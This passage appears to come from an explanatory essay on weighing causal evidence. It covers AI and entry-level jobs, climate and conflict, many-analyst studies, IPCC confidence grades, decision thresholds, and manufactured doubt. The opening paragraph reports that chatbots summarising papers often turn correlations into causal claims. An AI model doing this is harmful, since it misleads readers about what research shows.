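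When someone asks a chatbot to simplify a paper or explain what it means in practice, the chatbot often makes a correlation sound even more like a cause. "Workers who use AI more are more anxious" becomes "AI makes workers anxious", and someone may then recommend using less AI. With some prompts, however, chatbot summaries overstated causes less often than the papers' own abstracts did. A reader who relies on a chatbot can at least ask it how the researchers ruled out other causes.

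### How to read a body of studies

These checks take an afternoon, and they are worth doing before one believes any claim that rests on "research shows".

1. Search for the studies that found nothing. Try "no effect" and "null result" along with the topic, and include dissertations and conference papers. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) lists some less obvious traps. Reviewers tend to include studies that are easy to get hold of, cheap or free, or from their own discipline. If the precise studies show smaller effects than the noisy ones, rely on the precise ones.

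2. Compare the working paper, the draft that economists circulate before a journal accepts it, with later versions. A change in the main outcome or the sample deserves an explanation. So does a change in the headline number, which may only mean that the researchers switched measures, as with the 16% and 19% in the American payroll study.

3. Read the disclosures, and look for more than funding. Who owns the data? Could the owner have stopped the paper? It helps to ask which result the sponsor would have preferred to keep quiet, since a finding that hurts the sponsor is more believable.

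4. Check for preregistration, which means that the researchers published their plan of analysis before they saw the results. Some journals go further and accept a paper on the strength of its plan. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared psychology papers of this kind with ordinary ones. The ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis 96% of the time, and the papers accepted in advance did so 44% of the time. (Researchers may save their riskier ideas for the second format, which would explain some of the gap.)

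5. Look for several teams that analyzed the same data independently.

Preregistration is awkward for historical research, because a researcher who registers a plan to study African wars in the 1990s may already know what the data show. It would work better for research on AI's effect on young workers, because nobody has seen the 2027 employment figures yet. People who disagree about that effect could all write down now which comparison they will run and what result would change their minds.

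### When many teams analyze the same data

The dispute between Burke's and Buhaug's teams raised the question of how much a finding depends on the analyst rather than the data. Other researchers have since tested this by giving many teams the same data and question.

Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency to do so. The estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89, slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players, to 2.93, almost three times the odds, with a median of 1.31. If only one team had studied the question, the public could have heard almost any of those answers. The middle of the range is still informative, since hardly any team found the opposite effect.

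The outcome is less reassuring when the question is vaguer. In *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty*, Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Of more than 1,200 statistical models, about 58% showed no clear effect, 25% showed a significant reduction in support and 17% showed a significant increase. The teams' expertise and prior beliefs explained very little of the difference in results. Selecting for significant results could have produced a literature on either side from this one dataset.

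Economists found that some of the disagreement arises while researchers prepare their data, before they run a regression. For *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (2025), Huntington-Klein and colleagues asked 146 teams to estimate the same policy's effect on employment three times. When the teams chose their own methods, the middle half of their estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points. When they all had to use the same research design, the span was 4.0 points, partly because some teams didn't follow the instructions. It fell to 2.4 points when they also received data that had already been cleaned.

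Data-cleaning decisions matter at least as much for AI and jobs, since the American payroll estimates changed with how the researchers assigned workers to occupations. Another team can't simply repeat that work, because the records belong to a private company. The nearest substitute is a study by a different team using different data, such as Tucker's study of government records, which points the same way. Such agreement is stronger evidence than another paper from the same team, provided that both teams would have published the opposite result.

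## Wording a conclusion and acting before the cause is settled

Two researchers can agree on every number in the American payroll studies and still describe them very differently. One writes that jobs for beginners became scarcer as AI spread, and the other that AI destroyed those jobs. The second claim needs far more evidence. The table lists common wordings from weakest to strongest.

| Wording | What the evidence has to show | A case that fits |
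|---|---|---|
| "Occurred alongside" | Both things happened over the same period | Chatbots spread while Americans' trust in the media went on falling |
| "Is associated with" | The harm is more common where there is more of the cause | Young people's employment fell in occupations exposed to AI, relative to other occupations |
| "Raised the risk of" | The same, in a fair comparison that deals with confounders and pre-trends | Turkish pupils who practiced with an ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam that followed |
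| "Contributed to" one event | The cause was at work in that event, at every link of the chain | A false name on social media probably contributed to the first Southport riot |
| "Would not have happened without" | The other causes would not have been enough | Campaigners went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices |

The conclusions in the last two rows are about single events, so a writer can reach them without statistics, as with the hunger strikes. But good evidence that AI raises the risk of unrest in general would not show that it contributed to a particular riot.

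Writers often avoid choosing a row in the table by using a phrase like "linked to" or "fueled by", which could fit any of them. "May have contributed" is worse, because no evidence could show it to be false. It helps to pick a row and then add the place, the period, the comparison and the size. "AI is wiping out entry-level work" might become a worse headline that someone could check in every part: "In one large American payroll dataset, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about a fifth relative to other occupations between late 2022 and mid-2026. AI probably explains some of the gap, but other problems facing young graduates may explain much of it."

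### What "medium confidence" means

Climate scientists have a system for grading such statements. The IPCC's *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note*, from a July 2010 meeting, separates confidence from likelihood. Confidence reflects how good the evidence for a finding is and how much researchers agree about it. Likelihood is a probability, and "likely", for example, means a chance of at least 66%. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and got heads about half the time can have very high confidence that the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%.

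IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. This choice is a judgment, since the same pair of ratings can lead to different levels, according to *Health, Wellbeing, and the Changing Structure of Communities* (Cissé, McLeman and colleagues, 2021), the accepted draft of a chapter in the IPCC's sixth assessment.

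The separate ratings for evidence and agreement are often more useful than the final grade. Cissé and colleagues found little evidence, but medium agreement, that heat is associated with collective violence. For water availability, they found more evidence but less agreement. More studies would help with heat, whereas for water researchers need to work out why the existing studies conflict.

The IPCC's 2022 statement on conflict is in a different chapter, *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions*, by O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues. Buhaug was one of the chapter's lead authors. The statement has several parts, most of them graded separately.

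- Climate variability and extremes are associated with more conflict, more consistently for low-level violence than for major wars (medium confidence).
- The link is weak compared with other drivers, and depends on conditions such as poverty, political marginalization and reliance on farming (medium confidence).
- Climate affects the course of a conflict more than its outbreak (low confidence).
- The evidence is still too thin to blame armed conflict on climate change itself (no grade).

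"Medium" here describes the evidence, not the size of the effect, which is relatively weak according to the statement. The statement as a whole reaches the table's second row for variable weather but no row for human-caused warming.

Even with this system, a campaigner and a skeptic could both quote the same IPCC assessment accurately and seem to contradict each other. Cissé and colleagues open by calling climate hazards a contributing factor to violent conflict, with high confidence. Two pages later they have only medium confidence that such hazards have affected armed conflict within countries. The definitions explain some of the difference, because "violent conflict" is broader than "armed conflict" and a natural drought also counts as a climate hazard.

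Future Earth's *Medium confusion* argues that readers assign a wide range of numbers to the confidence terms, and that "medium confidence" after a general statement amounts to "we think that". These criticisms are fair, and they are a good reason to state the evidence next to the confidence term.

### The first United Nations assessment of AI

The nearest equivalent for AI, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), has no grades. The 40 experts who wrote it set out to record both consensus and disagreement. They carefully list gaps in the evidence, writing that current research allows no clear conclusion about the shape of labor-market effects and that the path from individual use of AI to outcomes such as epistemic erosion "remains poorly understood".

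Other chapters make stronger claims. One states that AI-made disinformation is undermining a trustworthy information ecosystem, and refers to documented cases of elections "heavily influenced" by deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video). But a later box on elections notes that some experts dispute whether the recent examples amount to AI-enabled interference. Neither passage is graded, so a reader can't tell which to rely on.

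The panel contrasts the decline in employment among young American workers with near-zero effects in Denmark, and treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the two teams used different methods, and early-career employment fell in Denmark too, so the contrast may be due as much to differences between the studies as to differences between the countries.

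If the panel used the IPCC's terms, it would probably rate the claim that AI has reduced young Americans' employment in exposed occupations as having medium evidence and low agreement, which suggests low confidence, or medium at best. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027, which would be a good time to introduce grades.

### How much proof a decision needs

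A claim that is too weak to publish may be strong enough to act on. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had helped show that smoking causes lung cancer, made this point in a 1965 lecture. He thought slight evidence would justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, because little would be lost if the suspicion was wrong. Replacing a factory oil that might cause cancer would take fair evidence, and making people give up cigarettes they enjoy would take very strong evidence.

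Researchers by convention accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, since others will build on what they publish. A civil court asks only whether the claim is more likely true than not, because wrongly making a defendant pay is about as bad as wrongly sending a victim away. In general, it makes sense to act once the probability that the cause is real exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{\text{cost of acting wrongly}}{\text{cost of acting wrongly} + \text{cost of waiting wrongly}}.$$

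If the two costs are equal, $p^*$ is one half, as in court.

Suppose call centers in a town are cutting staff, and the council thinks there is a 40% chance that AI is replacing them permanently and a 60% chance that the cause is a temporary slump, after which the jobs will come back. Retraining the staff would cost €10 million. If AI is the cause, retraining would save them €40 million in lost earnings, a net gain of €30 million, but in a slump the €10 million would be wasted. Retraining is therefore worth funding if the probability that AI is the cause is above $p^* = 10/(10 + 30)$, or 25%. The council's estimate is 40%, so it should pay for the retraining.

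Somebody then proposes a ban on AI in call centers. If AI isn't to blame, the ban would cost the town €90 million, because employers would leave. If AI is to blame, failing to ban it would cost a net €30 million. The threshold is now $p^* = 90/(90 + 30)$, or 75%, so the same 40% probability is far too low to justify the ban.

The council could also wait a year for better evidence. Suppose that evidence would settle the question, but waiting would cost the workers €10 million if AI is to blame. The table shows how much worse each choice is than the best one in hindsight, in millions of euros.

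| Choice | If AI is to blame | If it isn't | Expected, at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain now | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Never retrain | 30 | 0 | 12 |

Waiting a year is the best choice only because the council will have an answer by then. If it will know no more next year than it does now, waiting only delays the retraining, and it should retrain at once. The survey data that Meng and Chen examined couldn't exclude even the case in which employers turn every saved hour into job cuts, so another year of the same data might not settle much. The United Nations panel calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which evidence may arrive too late to inform the decision. Before deciding to wait, a government should ask which data will arrive, when, and whether they could change its decision.

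The formula gives every euro the same weight, even though taxpayers bear the loss if acting was a mistake and the call-center staff bear it if waiting was. Precautions can also cause harm. According to Cissé and colleagues, some projects meant to limit climate change or its effects have caused conflict, for example by displacing people or favoring one group over another.

### When blaming AI excuses somebody else

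In 2007 Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, wrote that the war in Darfur, in western Sudan, had begun as an ecological crisis that arose at least in part from climate change. Critics answered that this understated the responsibility of the Sudanese government, which had armed the militias that were burning villages. The timing also fit poorly, since rainfall in Darfur had dropped sharply around 1970, some three decades before the war.

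Critics made much the same point about Syria, saying that the drought story drew attention away from what the government had done. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Climate Change and Global Conflict* (2026), a summary of an expert roundtable, warns that climate explanations can play down government failures, and says that farm policy, rather than climate change, was largely responsible for Syria's water shortage. Yet the same summary repeats part of the drought story, stating that drought worsened the unrest before the war and citing Selby's team, who had found no good evidence for that.

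In the opinion article *The challenges of the increasing institutionalization of climate security*, Hardt, Jayaram and colleagues argue that blame also shifts between countries. They say that rich countries that describe climate change as a threat multiplier leave poor countries to cope with the effects, although the rich ones emitted far more per person. The article does not test whether this language changes what governments do.

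Governments and employers could use AI as an excuse in the same way. A government facing riots over prices can blame AI-made videos and avoid talking about prices. An education minister can blame chatbots for a fall in test scores that began years before they existed, and some employers already blame AI for layoffs they ordered for other reasons. Deepfakes also let an official caught on a genuine video claim that it is fake, which the United Nations panel calls the liar's dividend.

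All these excuses wrongly assume that blame is a fixed amount, so that any blame assigned to AI reduces someone else's. Causes that interact don't divide a harm in that way, as the two 60% shares showed. If fake videos and high prices were both necessary for a riot, showing that the videos mattered doesn't make the government any less responsible for the prices.

### When demanding proof delays action

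The opposite danger is that people who profit from a harm insist on more proof than anyone can supply. In January 1954, American tobacco companies advertised in hundreds of newspapers that there was no proof cigarettes caused lung cancer, and promised to pay for research. Large studies had already found far more lung cancer among smokers than among nonsmokers. The companies kept asking for more certainty for decades, and in 1969 an executive at one of them wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product".

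A company that sells AI could easily do this. It could cite surveys that find no significant job loss without saying how large a loss those surveys can't rule out. It could demand proof for each worker, which statistics can't provide, or withhold the usage data that would settle the matter. The parallel with tobacco is loose so far, because leaders of some AI companies have predicted heavy job losses.

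Doubt can also be honest, and much of the skepticism about AI and jobs is well founded. We can tell honest doubt from dishonest doubt by asking skeptics what result would change their minds and whether they will help someone get it. The tobacco companies never named a result that would have satisfied them.

### Measures that work whatever AI's share

Some decisions don't depend on settling the cause. Burke and colleagues describe three studies, in India, Mexico and Indonesia, of whether a safety net weakens the link between weather and violence or suicide. All three used a similar design. Write $W$ for the size of a weather shock, $P$ for whether a place has the program (1 if so, 0 if not) and $Y$ for the harm:

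$$Y_{it} = \beta W_{it} + \gamma\,(W_{it} \times P_{it}) + \cdots$$

A one-unit shock adds $\beta$ to the harm without the program and $\beta + \gamma$ with it. If $\gamma$ cancels much of $\beta$, the program protects people.

In India, poor monsoons had led to more fighting with Maoist rebels, but the link weakened after a law guaranteed rural households up to 100 days of paid public work a year. Mexico's cash transfers weakened the link between heat and homicide for only a few years. In Indonesia, poor rainfall led to more suicides, and Burke and colleagues report that a cash-transfer program reduced that link by two thirds.

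None of these results required knowing what share of the violence weather caused. They do depend on a fair comparison between places with and without the program, which is hard to get when governments choose where to start. India, for instance, began with its poorest districts.

Income isn't the only path from climate to conflict, so cash payments may not be a complete remedy. In a laboratory in Nairobi, people from politically disadvantaged ethnic groups became more destructive towards other players in a game when the room was hot. Clashes between herders and farmers in the Sahel are less sensitive to rainfall where herders are better represented in national government, which suggests that some of the remedy is political.

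For job loss, the closest match is probably unemployment insurance, and some of the best evidence comes from Brazil. Researchers there followed workers through mass layoffs and found that losing a job raised the chance of committing a crime by 23% on average. Among workers who qualified for unemployment benefits, the rise appeared only when the benefits ran out. As in Mexico, the protection was temporary. The layoffs had many causes, and nothing suggests that the benefits would work less well if the cause were AI.

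Some good evidence also supports wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. An American program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade offered it only to those aged 50 or over. Economists compared people on either side of that age limit and found that those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more over the following years. It is not known whether this holds for 23-year-olds.

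Both measures also miss the people in the payroll finding. Firms mostly stopped hiring beginners, and someone who has never had a job has no wage to insure and usually no right to benefits. Paid first jobs would reach them. After the financial crisis, Britain's Future Jobs Fund paid for six-month jobs for unemployed young people. Two years after starting, participants were more likely to be in unsubsidized work than similar young people who hadn't taken part. But that was a recession, and the jobs participants moved into came back. If AI removes beginners' work permanently, a six-month job may not lead to unsubsidized work.

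A government could test whether paid first jobs reduce youth unemployment in regions exposed to AI by introducing them region by region, in an order chosen by lottery. Researchers could then use the design from India, Mexico and Indonesia, with AI exposure in place of the weather, to compare exposed regions that have the program with exposed regions still waiting for it. The government would need to estimate AI's share of the unemployment only if it wanted AI companies to pay for the program.
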